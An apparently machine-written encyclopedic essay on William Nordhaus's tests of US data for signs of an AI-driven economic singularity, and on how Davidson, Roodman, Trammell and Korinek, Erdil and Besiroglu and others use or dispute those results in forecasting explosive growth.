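# William Nordhaus's singularity tests in the debate over AI-driven explosive growth

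## Nordhaus's growth model, his tests and their results

William Nordhaus's singularity tests check US economic data for signs that computers and artificial intelligence are about to push growth into lasting acceleration. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, calls this turning point an *economic singularity*, and in his tests it comes when growth crosses 20% a year. He set out the tests in a 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, and published them under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. Both times, he concluded that the singularity is not near. Some people who forecast AI's economic effects have since used the results as evidence against very fast growth any time soon. Others reply that we cannot learn much about an economy that doesn't need human workers from data on one that still does.

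Nordhaus is best known for his work on the economics of climate change, which won him a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, though IEEE Spectrum took the headline of its report on the award from his singularity paper. The introduction to the 2021 article begins with worries about stagnation, from Malthus through the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s to Robert Gordon's argument that a decline in fundamental inventions might slow growth. It then turns to the idea that growth might instead accelerate rapidly. The most prominent believers in that idea were computer scientists, and Nordhaus warns economists that it may look like science fiction. But the idea has a solid starting point in the falling cost of computing. Nordhaus estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014.

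The computer scientists had no explicit economic model of how cheap computation would affect growth in the rest of the economy. Nordhaus wrote one and derived from it a list of changes that should appear in the statistics before a singularity. He meant the list to track over time whether the economy was approaching a singularity, not to argue for or against the idea.

### Substitution, shares and productivity

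Most of the argument depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, define it in terms of prices. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines become 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms use 0.5% more machines relative to labor. Their spending on machines falls relative to wages because the lower price outweighs the larger quantity. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 1.25% more machines and their relative spending on machines rises. An input that becomes abundant therefore takes a growing share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and a shrinking share if it is below 1. The elasticity was below 1 for food, so people spent a smaller part of their incomes on it as it became plentiful. It was above 1 for factory goods that competed with handmade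 ones, and spending on the factory goods grew.

The *capital share* is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. In developed countries it has historically stayed near one third. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is the output growth left over after economists subtract the contributions of growth in labor and capital. They usually treat it as a rough measure of technical progress. *Information capital* is the part of the capital stock made up of computers, software, and related equipment and intellectual property.

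### Two routes to a singularity

Nordhaus considers one route through what people buy and another through how firms produce.

On the demand side, suppose the economy makes ordinary goods and computer-produced goods, and the computer-produced ones keep getting cheaper. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, spending on them relative to ordinary goods changes each year by

(σ − 1) × g

where σ is the elasticity of substitution in consumers' tastes and g is the rate at which the relative price falls. A price that halves every eighteen months gives a g of roughly 46% a year. With σ at 0.5, relative spending on computer goods then shrinks at about 23% a year. People get more computing all the time and care less and less about getting more, so the slow-moving goods end up setting the pace of the whole economy. With σ at 1 or above, computer goods hold or enlarge their place in the budget,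 and their rapid improvement feeds through to total consumption. Trammell and Korinek point out that this route gives a large jump in the growth rate and not an explosion: growth settles at a higher level and stays there.

The supply-side route can produce continuing acceleration. Here the survey writes output as

Y = ((AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

where K is capital, L is labor, A and B are the productivity of each, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between them. When ε is below 1, ρ is negative, and output can never exceed BL however much capital a country piles up. Tom Davidson, in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a 2021 report, gives the example of handing out laptops. The first ones make people more productive. Eventually there is nobody left to use the next one.

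When ε is above 1, that ceiling disappears. Machines can produce goods with very little labor, and part of that output is invested in more machines, which produce still more. If people save a constant fraction s of output, the long-run growth rate switches from the smaller to the larger of sA, the rate at which capital can reproduce itself, and the rate at which workers' productivity B improves. For example, if people save 20% of output, a unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output a year, and B improves by 2% a year, then sA is 6% and long-run growth rises from 2% to 6%.

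That is faster but still steady. For growth to keep accelerating, A has to keep rising as well, and Nordhaus assumes that it does. In the model, the growth rate then rises with sA without limit.

So on both routes the threshold is an elasticity of 1, and unless it is crossed, even spectacular progress in computing has less and less effect on overall growth. In the abstract of the 2015 paper, Nordhaus calls the substitutability between information and conventional inputs the key question. Current evidence on the broader question of how easily capital substitutes for labor does not favor a singularity. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later edition of the survey, put today's elasticity between labor and capital as a whole at no more than 1. That estimate covers all capital, including buildings and trucks, so the elasticity for information capital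 alone could be higher.

### The simulation

Nordhaus quantified the supply-side route with a model that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the working paper. In the model, labor stays constant, all technical progress raises the productivity of capital, at 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth speeds up. In the 2015 version, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. The rate of innovation stays constant throughout, as Hanson notes, so all of the acceleration comes from capital's growing weight in the economy.

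The formula above explains the long wait. An elasticity of 1.25 makes ρ equal to 0.2, and the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is then the fifth root of the ratio of AK to BL. For capital's income to double relative to labor's, AK has to grow 32-fold. Technical progress of 10% a year would take about 36 years to achieve this by itself, although a growing stock of machines shortens the time. But in the late stage, when capital takes nearly all income, growth is close to sA, so the growth rate itself rises by 10% a year. An economy growing at 20% would be growing at 40% a little over seven years later.

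The 70-year estimate depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, AK would need to grow only fourfold to double capital's relative income, which would take under 15 years with progress at 10% a year.

Wages rise quickly in this simulation because capital becomes immensely plentiful and still complements labor a little, which makes each worker more valuable. With labor and B fixed, wages in the model grow 80% as fast as output, so workers' share of income falls toward zero.

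### The tests and the score

Nordhaus used this model to derive signs that should appear in the data before growth takes off, and he looked for them in US statistics up to 2014. The table combines figures from the 2015 working paper with results from an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, which summarizes each test.

| Measure | Change expected before a singularity | US record | Result |
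|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | Accelerates | About 1.3% a year, no acceleration | Negative |
| Capital share | Rises toward 100% | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but only around 2100 |
| Price of capital goods | Falls fast | Falls fairly slowly outside computers | Negative |
| Capital-output ratio (capital stock relative to yearly output) | Rises | Slow decline | Negative |
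| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises until it dominates | Rising, but more than 100 years from dominance | Positive, but distant |
| Wage growth | Accelerates | Slowing | Negative |
| Share of spending on computer-produced goods | Rises | Evidence against, on balance | Negative |

That makes five negative results and two positive ones, which is also the score in Davidson's report.

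The TFP result is probably the most damaging. In the simulation, TFP growth equals 10% times the share of income earned by the improving kind of capital. If that share is a tenth, TFP grows 1% a year, and if it is half, 5%. An economy in which the share is rising should therefore show TFP growth rising decade by decade, even if the pace of innovation is constant, but Nordhaus found no such rise.

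The wage test is weaker, because it depends on machines being good but imperfect substitutes for people. In their later edition, Trammell and Korinek show that if machines could replace workers perfectly, rapid capital growth would leave wages growing at their old slow rate, or not at all, while output exploded. Slow wage growth is therefore evidence against Nordhaus's own scenario, but not against one with perfect substitution. Economists also disagree about which way the capital-output ratio should move, so Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web tracker that builds on the 2021 article, drops that test.

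The seven results are also not independent. A commenter in the forum thread sorts the evidence into two classes: the economy is not getting much more productive, and the trends in capital and information technology fit a singularity only on a scale of a century or more. Slow productivity growth and slow wage growth are largely the same fact, so a score of five to two overstates the breadth of the evidence.

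Accounts of the tests differ on how many there are. Hanson counts six predictions in the 2015 paper, four of them rejected. The forum summary also lists six, with four failures and two slow successes. Davidson counts seven, with five failures. The extra test is most likely the demand-side one, which Trammell and Korinek describe as a search for a rising share of income going to computer-produced goods, and which the six-item lists leave out. The Stanford lab also lists six tests, but in place of capital prices and wages it has the substitutability of capital for labor and the amount of productivity growth that official accounts miss. Both the forum's list and Stanford's include TFP, the capital share, the capital-output ratio and the information-capital share, so these four are the safest to treat as the core tests.

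### Where the year 2100 comes from

The date most often attached to Nordhaus's results, around 2100, comes from a linear extrapolation. He takes the rise in the capital share since 2000, about 0.47 percentage points a year, and extends it until the share reaches 80%. Starting from one third, the share has to rise about 47 points, which takes about 99 years at that pace.

If effective capital outgrows effective labor at a constant rate, the model implies that the capital share follows an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. Fitted to the same starting point and initial pace, that curve reaches 80% after about 98 years, so the choice between them hardly matters. A more serious weakness is that capital's lead over labor widens at an accelerating rate in the simulation, so a forecaster who extends the early trend will put the date too late. The forecast can also be too early, because a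 capital share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers, and in that case the trend doesn't indicate when a singularity would occur. Davidson calls the extrapolation naive, and 2100 is best read as a description of how slowly the share was moving.

Nordhaus ran three of the tests on information capital specifically. The results are slightly more favorable to a singularity than those from broader data, but none suggests one within a few decades. According to Coefficient Giving, the test based on information capital's share of the total capital stock points to a date more than a century away. Another points toward explosive growth but gives no date, and the third points away from it.

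### The charge of mismeasurement

One objection to these results is that official statistics may miss much of what people gain from search engines, free software and better devices. If those gains are large and growing, productivity could be accelerating without showing up in the statistics.

In 2015 Nordhaus considered a 10% error in measuring goods that make up 2.5% of GDP, and concluded that an error of that size could not hide much growth. It would amount to 0.25% of GDP, which would have a negligible effect on the trend if statisticians missed it only once. If they missed a further 0.25% every year, they would understate annual growth by a quarter of a percentage point. That is not trivial next to TFP growth of 1.3%, but it is far below the acceleration that the simulation requires. For mismeasurement to hide an approaching singularity, the missing output would have to be many times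 larger and growing quickly during the years the tests cover.

The defense works less well for goods that have no price, because they barely enter GDP and their weight in the accounts is a poor guide to their value. It also applies much more to the productivity and wage tests than to the others, since free goods such as search engines don't explain why the capital share rises so slowly.

In the 2021 article, Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative and says that it rests on "economic trends to date", though his data on those trends end in 2014. He presents the tests as a way to get early warning of a singularity.

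## The case for reading the results as evidence against explosive growth soon

Forecasters have turned Nordhaus's results into an argument about when AI could transform the economy:

1. Explosive growth means growth of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) above 30% a year. Before it began, the economy would change in ways that show up in official statistics.
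2. Nordhaus looked for such changes in US data up to 2014. Most were absent, and the rest were very slow.
3. So explosive growth is not close.

How long the results rule out explosive growth depends on how far ahead of it the changes Nordhaus tests for would appear in the statistics. If they appear 30 years ahead, their absence in 2014 rules out explosive growth until 2044, but if they appear only five years ahead, it rules out nothing after 2019. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes about 70 years to become extreme, so the changes appear decades ahead, but the argument holds only if this is also true of the real economy.

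The argument also goes from a threshold of 20% growth in one country to 30% worldwide. The higher threshold makes little difference, because growth in the late stage of the simulation rises from 20% to 30% in just over four years. Extending the argument from the US to the world is less safe, because US data could miss the early stages of a boom elsewhere. Davidson says, while discussing obstacles to fast growth, that a single country removing them would be enough.

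### Hanson's reading

Robin Hanson accepted the results in 2015 and added to them in *Failed Singularity Model*. The model needs an elasticity of substitution above 1, and he pointed out that the best estimates for labor and capital are below 1. He did not count this among the four failed predictions.

But Hanson thought all this applied only to Nordhaus's model, which he called "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". He asked his readers for a simple, concrete model that fits the data better. Hanson had published his own model in 2001, in a paper that Davidson later listed among those on AI and growth he had studied most closely.

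Hanson's caution seems right. The tests can reject Nordhaus's scenario, but they count against explosive growth in general only if other routes to it would produce the same patterns in the data. We already know that some wouldn't, because wages need not grow faster if machines replace workers perfectly.

### Davidson's use of the tests

Tom Davidson came to the tests with a more specific question, whether economics gives us good reason to dismiss high estimates of the chance that AI will drive explosive growth. His employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a report that gave AI about a 50% chance of driving GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year by 2050, and about an 80% chance by 2100. If economists could show that growth would stay near 3% until 2100, Cotra's estimates would be far too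 high.

One objection he considered is that no part of the economy shows signs of explosive growth. Manufacturing was growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected GDP. By analogy, if world growth were about to reach 30% a year, some sector that could come to dominate the economy should already be growing that fast.

Davidson agreed that the signs should come first and called the objection partially convincing, but he didn't know how far ahead they would appear, what they would look like, or whether they were already there. He suggested machine learning as a possible early sign. The deep learning market was forecast to grow by an average of 42% a year between 2017 and 2023. Plenty of small sectors grow that fast for a while without affecting world growth, but Davidson thought machine learning might be different because it could eventually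 automate a large amount of mental work.

The warning from a single sector could be short. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and everything else grows 3% a year. Few sectors could keep growing 42% a year, but one that did would reach a tenth of the economy in about 15 years.

Davidson used Nordhaus's tests in his report to conclude that US macroeconomic data, as of 2014, did not look the way they should if AI were about to cause explosive growth. This lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but did not significantly change his probability for 2050–2100. He did not say how much the first probability fell, or whether his probability for the 2040s changed.

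Davidson chose 2040 by judging how much warning the data would give. He described it as three decades after Nordhaus's last data point, though the gap is 26 years. He expected the macroeconomic data to give more warning than GDP alone, but he was unsure how much more, and he cited an argument that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind its cutting edge. So he applied the tests only to roughly the next two decades. Strictly, evidence against explosive growth before 2040 should also raise the probability of every later date, and of "never", though only slightly if he gave the early years little weight to begin with.

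### Two probabilities

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10% in the main text and at about 30% in an appendix. For both figures, he estimates the chance that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time, then multiplies it by the chance that explosive growth follows.

In the main text he uses lower bounds of 30% for the first step and a third for the second, so the product is more than 10%. In the appendix he uses best guesses. He puts the chance of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top-quality person could do remotely, at about 45% by 2080, and the chance that such AI leads to explosive growth at about 60%. Multiplying these gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from other causes brings the total to about 28%, which he rounds to 30%.

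The 10% is therefore a floor that he is fairly confident about, while the 30% is a loose guess. He writes that on another day it might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. The appendix also uses a slightly different definition, which requires output per person, rather than total output, to grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years.

None of these inputs comes from Nordhaus's tests. Davidson based the 45% on Cotra's work on computing costs, surveys of AI experts, and his own estimate from historical analogies. He got the 60% by multiplying an 80% chance that the growth models are right about such AI by a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck gets in the way. Because he counts AI that arrives as late as 2080, he could become much more doubtful that it will arrive before 2040 and still keep most of his 30%.

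Economists would probably give a much lower figure than his. In a survey that Christensen published in 2018, no expert gave even a 10% chance that income per person would grow by more than 6% a year on average until 2100. Davidson found this the most compelling evidence for growth staying near its present rate. Still, the survey had no direct question about explosive growth, and the experts rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

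### The same article as support for explosive growth

Davidson also uses Nordhaus's article to argue for the other side. Nordhaus's model is among those Davidson studied in which growth accelerates once capital can replace labor easily enough. These are standard models of growth since 1900 with one assumption changed, so Davidson thinks they show that explosive growth is a respectable economic possibility.

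Nordhaus's model describes what would happen if machines became good enough substitutes for people, and his tests check whether it had begun to happen by 2014. A forecaster can accept both the model and the test results without contradiction, and conclude that explosive growth is possible but was not close in 2014.

Nordhaus's simulation may overstate how much warning would precede explosive growth, because it leaves out AI's effect on research. In his model, AI replaces people only in producing goods and services, and technical progress arrives at a fixed rate set outside the model. Davidson puts about 80% of his weight on theories in which research drives growth. In those theories, AI that can do research also speeds up innovation, which raises output and pays for more AI. The route Davidson thinks most likely could therefore give much less warning than the 70 years of gradual change in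 Nordhaus's simulation.

### Nordhaus against Roodman

When the published article appeared in 2021, the person who opened the Effective Altruism Forum thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* asked whether the tests were a good check on predictions about AI. The commenter who sorted the results into two classes accepted both as evidence against a singularity soon. Based only on "outside-view economic arguments", meaning broad trends rather than the details of AI, this commenter would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%.

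That is a weaker endorsement than it may sound, because the commenter still gave a singularity soon a meaningful probability and thought that even one a century away would be among the most important facts about the future. Nordhaus's tests don't give a probability. The person who started the thread read him as probably giving a singularity no more than about a 10% chance before 2100, but wasn't sure and suggested that someone ask him.

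Another participant asked whether "below 50%" meant giving up on David Roodman's projection. Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, had fitted a model in 2020 to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE. Growth sped up over that period, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Roodman attributes this to a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. Extended forward, his model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

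The participant guessed that the commenter would answer no, giving Nordhaus's paper more weight because it was more detailed and trustworthy, but still giving Roodman's model a decent amount. Max Daniel thought that this would be the wrong reaction. He wrote that the paper was not new evidence, because Nordhaus had circulated it since September 2015, well before Roodman's work, and that it was not clearly more detailed. Roodman's model includes random variation, which makes it more mathematically sophisticated in that respect, while Nordhaus's makes more theoretical assumptions about how capital and labor combine. The first commenter agreed that Nordhaus's method was not inherently more trustworthy, since it rests on a fairly small amount of short-term data and "a much more opinionated model".

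The same commenter doubted Roodman's dates for reasons that had little to do with Nordhaus. Periods of acceleration tend to cluster, as do periods of stagnation, so after about 40 years of relative stagnation we should expect more of it. Roodman's model doesn't account for this pattern, which the commenter thought would delay his dates by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter added that population growth may have driven the past acceleration and is unlikely to do so again.

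Davidson had made a similar correction. Roodman's model implies that the world economy should already have been growing at about 7% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades. Davidson's alternative starts from the actual growth rate and changes it each time GWP grows by a set factor, drawing the size of the change at random from history. On average, growth has risen by about 40% with each doubling of GWP. If that continued, growth starting at 3.5% would pass 30% after seven doublings, which would take about 65 years.

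With Davidson's preferred settings, the full model gives a median date of 2093, about 50 years later than Roodman's. Davidson thinks the model probably overcorrects. It still gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never comes. The median happens to be close to the 2100 date that people take from Nordhaus, but it is the middle of a very wide range, while Nordhaus's date comes from extending the trend in the capital share in a straight line. Nordhaus's tests add something at the early end of that range, because growth above 30% by 2036 would leave little time for the changes he looked for.

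Readers on the forum LessWrong also discussed Davidson's report. One welcomed this kind of economic analysis for estimating AI timelines and asked which indicators would be most useful. That reader summarized Davidson as doubting explosive growth before 2050, but the date Davidson gave for the effect of Nordhaus's tests was 2040.

### What the reviewers made of the evidence

Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, raised a point in *Comments on GWP Growth* that bears on the argument, though it isn't about the tests themselves. Davidson reports him as suggesting that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow at 30% a year while the human economy it interacts with never does. Such growth could be hard to see in statistics on wages and consumer spending.

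Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the past than Davidson does. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, and computers have spread through both production and research, yet overall growth has not accelerated. Jones explains this by bottlenecks. When we get very good at making something, its price collapses and it shrinks as a share of the economy, which leaves the work we haven't learned to do faster. One farmer with a combine harvester can bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent.

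Davidson takes the missing acceleration to mean that explosive growth has not arrived yet, while Jones thinks it is what we should expect from any technology that cannot do nearly everything, and so counts it as evidence against explosive growth at any date. Jones calls 30% growth very unlikely but doesn't give a probability.

Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much bottlenecks would limit growth. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase in output, using what he understood to be a standard elasticity of substitution between tasks, two thirds. By the same formula, Jones's figure implies an elasticity of about 0.37. At 30% a year, output quadruples in a little over five years, so even on Davidson's numbers, automating half of all tasks would produce a burst of growth too short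 to meet the ten-year definition of explosive growth in his appendix. Davidson replied that AI might then move on to other things people want, such as much longer lives. Jones found a limited period of 30% growth, "like a decade", more plausible than a sustained one.

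## The objection that past data cannot show a takeoff before AI replaces labor broadly

Jones counts decades of automation without faster growth as evidence against an explosion at any date. Others think those decades are almost no evidence either way. In their view, a takeoff (the start of the move from ordinary to explosive growth) happens only when machines can do most or all of the work people are paid for, and the economy can look normal until then. A commenter on a forum post about Nordhaus's article wrote that the singularity is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

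How much warning past data can give of a takeoff depends on how the change happens, so it is too strong to say that they cannot show one "by definition". But two serious arguments support the objection. The first is that AI would change the elasticity of substitution itself, so data from before the change describe a different kind of economy. The second is that most of the gains from automation come at the end, when it removes the last bottlenecks.

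### If AI changes the elasticity

In Nordhaus's simulation the elasticity is 1.25 from the first year, so the economy is already on its way to a singularity, and he tests for progress along that path. Most arguments for explosive growth start from an economy that isn't on the path yet. In many of the models Davidson studied for Coefficient Giving, the crucial condition is that the elasticity between capital and labor *rises* above 1.

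This matters because the capital share behaves in opposite ways on the two sides of 1. In the standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is proportional to

k^((ε − 1)/ε)

where k is effective capital per effective worker and ε is the elasticity. Suppose capital starts with a third of income and k doubles. If ε is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, and capital's share falls to about 30%. If ε is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and the share rises to about 36%.

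An economist who watched the first economy for a century would correctly observe that piling up machines never raised capital's share, but this would not show whether some later technology would push ε past 1. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on AI, growth and existential risk, describes the change as a switch in the source of growth. In the twentieth century, growth came from technology that made workers more productive. The paper argues that once people stop being the bottleneck, growth would come from accumulating computers and robots.

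The switch could also be abrupt. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which people already know how to build robots that can replace workers, but the robots cost too much. Wages rise as ordinary technology improves, until a robot becomes cheaper than a worker. Until then, nobody builds robots and growth is steady. Afterwards, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

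Hanson's 2001 model has a similar threshold. Output grows at 4.3% a year before machines take over most jobs and at roughly 40% afterwards. Someone who saw only the earlier growth rate would not predict the later one.

Even steady automation can look like ordinary growth in the data. In another model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, production requires many tasks, all essential. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and each worker's contribution becomes more valuable. In the statistics, this looks the same as technology that makes workers more productive. If firms automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is constant and workers keep a stable share of income. Capital becomes a perfect substitute for labor only if firms automate everything, or automate faster than they can supply the machines.

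So we can't use Nordhaus's results to estimate how likely AI is to change the elasticity. We also have less reason to take the year 2100 seriously, since that date comes from extending a trend from before any such change.

Even if this objection is right, a takeoff could still come with warning. If AI raised the elasticity of substitution to 1.25 and no further, growth would then follow something like Nordhaus's 70-year simulation, leaving decades to notice. An explosion with little warning would require a much larger increase, to nearly perfect substitution, or a faster route such as automated research.

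### Why the growth may come late

The second argument starts from the bottlenecks that Jones describes. In Davidson's cheese sandwich example, machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to put them together, so automating that last step raises sandwich production far more than automating the first two did.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this into a simple formula. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They imagine an economy made up of many equally important tasks that depend on one another. AI automates some of them so cheaply that their supply is practically unlimited, and all the economy's other inputs move to the tasks that are left. Output then rises by a factor of

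f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where f is the share of tasks that AI has *not* automated and ρ measures how well one task can stand in for another. A more negative ρ means tighter bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu use ρ = −1 in one of their examples, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. The factor is then 1/f², so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by four, and automating 90% multiplies it by 100.

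Now suppose AI automates 1% of all tasks each year. That is 1% of the tasks people still do at the start, 2% halfway through, and 10% when a tenth remain. As this share rises, automation adds more to output each year. It adds about 2% in the first year and about 4% a year at the halfway point, but passes 30% a year only when AI has automated about 92% of tasks. The table applies the formula to three speeds of automation.

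| Share of all tasks automated each year | Added growth in the first year | Tasks automated when added growth passes 30% | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 92% | 92 |
| 3% | 6% | 76% | 25 |
| 10% | 23% | 19% | 2 |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume a constant pace of automation, no other technical progress, and workers and equipment that move to new tasks instantly and at no cost. The assumption of unlimited supply matters most near the end, where the formula sends output towards infinity. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI could add only nine times the present input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They also estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, and they consider this argument less robust than their other arguments for explosive growth.

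In the slow case, the early decades would be easy to miss. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, so an extra 2% from automation could be mistaken for ordinary progress, and that extra growth would take another 32 years to reach 3%. But the late surge builds over years. Added growth passes 10% about 13 years before it passes 30%, and growth of 10% a year in the United States would be obvious.

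In the fast case there are only two years of warning, but growth isn't concentrated at the end, since it exceeds Nordhaus's 20% threshold in the first year. So bottlenecks can make the start of a slow takeoff hard to detect, but only rapid automation leaves us with almost no warning.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the move to full automation could plausibly take about 30 to 40 years at most. That is close to the middle row of the table, where growth jumps by 6 percentage points at once. If their formula is roughly right, US data up to 2014 show that automation on this scale had not begun, but they don't show when it would begin.

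In Epoch's later work, growth speeds up earlier in the process of automation. *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model in which investment in AI leads to automation, automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI has automated roughly 50–70%. The model has milder bottlenecks (ρ = −0.65) than the example above, and it includes the growth from reinvestment that the simple formula leaves out.

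The dates in GATE should not be taken literally. Its default run has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the largest announced commitments were around $500 billion. With three factors added that slow growth, including investors who doubt that full automation is possible, the economy grows 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. That is still fast enough to show up in economic statistics while people do most of the work.

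### What odds Erdil and Besiroglu give

In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Later they give nearly the same odds conditional on AI that can do most or all tasks arriving this century. The two statements are consistent only if such AI is very likely. On their scale, "about as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%, so an 80% chance of the AI and a 60% chance of explosive growth given that AI would fit both statements, since they multiply to 48%. They acknowledge that they don't argue for the unconditional figure in the paper.

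They consider obstacles including regulation, shortages of land or energy, and slow automation. They judge each unlikely to block explosive growth, meaning a probability of 10–33% on their scale, and warn against multiplying the probabilities as if the obstacles were independent. They also warn that the forecast applies growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

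### Who is arguing with Nordhaus

Other people can use the Epoch authors' reasoning against Nordhaus's tests, but none of it was written as a reply to him. Erdil and Besiroglu don't mention or cite him, and Potlogea and Ho don't mention him either. Erdil and Besiroglu bring up back-loaded growth to answer a different objection, that slow automation would spread the gains too thinly for growth ever to become explosive.

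The critics who name Nordhaus are the forum commenter, Trammell and Korinek, and Davidson, who asked how much warning the tests give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also names him, but as one view among several. It reports his conclusion that 20% growth is at least 100 years away, alongside models in which AI makes explosive growth plausible.

Trammell and Korinek are the most interesting of these because they accept Nordhaus's findings. In the September 2025 revision of their survey, they add that extending his analysis to 2025 doesn't change the conclusions. But they say a dramatic change could still come soon, because one theory of how it would happen "predicts minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators".

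They mean the theory in which AI automates research first. They estimate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so research effort could multiply several times within a part of the economy too small to noticeably affect national totals.

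It is much less clear whether automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth. For the whole US economy, the best-known estimate is that technology grows only about a third as fast as research effort. At that rate, automated research alone would produce a burst of progress that fades, because each round of discoveries contributes too little to the next. Estimates for software and computer chips have technology growing faster than research effort, which would allow progress to keep accelerating. Even a temporary burst could matter if it led to earlier development of the machines that automate everything else.

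### Economic effects lag behind technology

In 2017, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the argument about lags that Davidson cites. Businesses have to reorganize before they get much out of a new technology, and national statistics may understate its longer-term effects. Disappointing past data are therefore compatible with optimism about the technology's eventual effects.

This explains well how AI can be impressive while productivity figures are unremarkable. It is a weaker argument for an explosion without warning, because the explosion is also an economic effect. If firms need 20 years to reorganize around AI, explosive growth will be delayed too, and signs of the reorganization should build up in the meantime. A lag shortens the warning only if it delays the indicators more than it delays growth.

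Poor measurement could hide faster growth, but the known errors are small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would have raised measured US growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

### Replies to the objection

AI is unlikely to become capable of every job at once, so automation should show up in some sectors before others. This is a strong reply to the claim that a takeoff is invisible, but it only partly defends Nordhaus's tests, because most of them use economy-wide totals. A newly automated sector may shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did in Jones's example, so the change would be obvious in that sector's data but hard to find in the totals.

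Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which even the test based on the capital share could fail during the explosion. In this case, machines can build more machines without people, but consumer goods still need workers. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in producing consumer goods is exactly 1, workers there keep a constant share of income while consumption grows explosively. They set this case aside because it depends on that exact value.

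Nordhaus could also reply that he designed the tests to be repeated, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now does with a similar set of indicators. Repeating them answers much of the objection if the warning period is ten or twenty years, but far less of it if the period is only two, because economic statistics come out late and are often revised. Nordhaus's article appeared seven years after his data ended.

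A theory is hard to check if no data can count against it until the explosion has nearly started. A forecaster could hold on to it through any number of decades without faster growth. This is a fair complaint about the claim that a takeoff is "invisible by definition". It is less fair to Trammell and Korinek, who say only that data showing no acceleration can't *definitively* refute an imminent change. Their theory also depends on things people can study beforehand, such as the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu list several more questions that could change their minds, including the cost of building robots that can do physical work. Unfavorable answers would be evidence against explosive growth regardless of what GDP was doing.

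### How far quiet data should move a forecaster

Quiet data can be evidence without being strong evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on the expected warning. Take a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that explosive growth is coming. Suppose the data would look quiet 95% of the time if no explosion were coming, and half the time if one were. The forecaster then looks and finds quiet data. The probability of an explosion becomes

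(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

That is a substantial drop, but if the data would look quiet 90% of the time even when explosive growth was coming, the same calculation gives 19%, and the forecaster has learned almost nothing from the data.

Unusual data would raise the first forecaster's estimate from 20% to 71%, but the second's from 20% to only 33%. Someone who thinks a takeoff would give little warning should therefore also be slower to see one in the statistics.

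## Which measurements would give earlier warning, and what they show now

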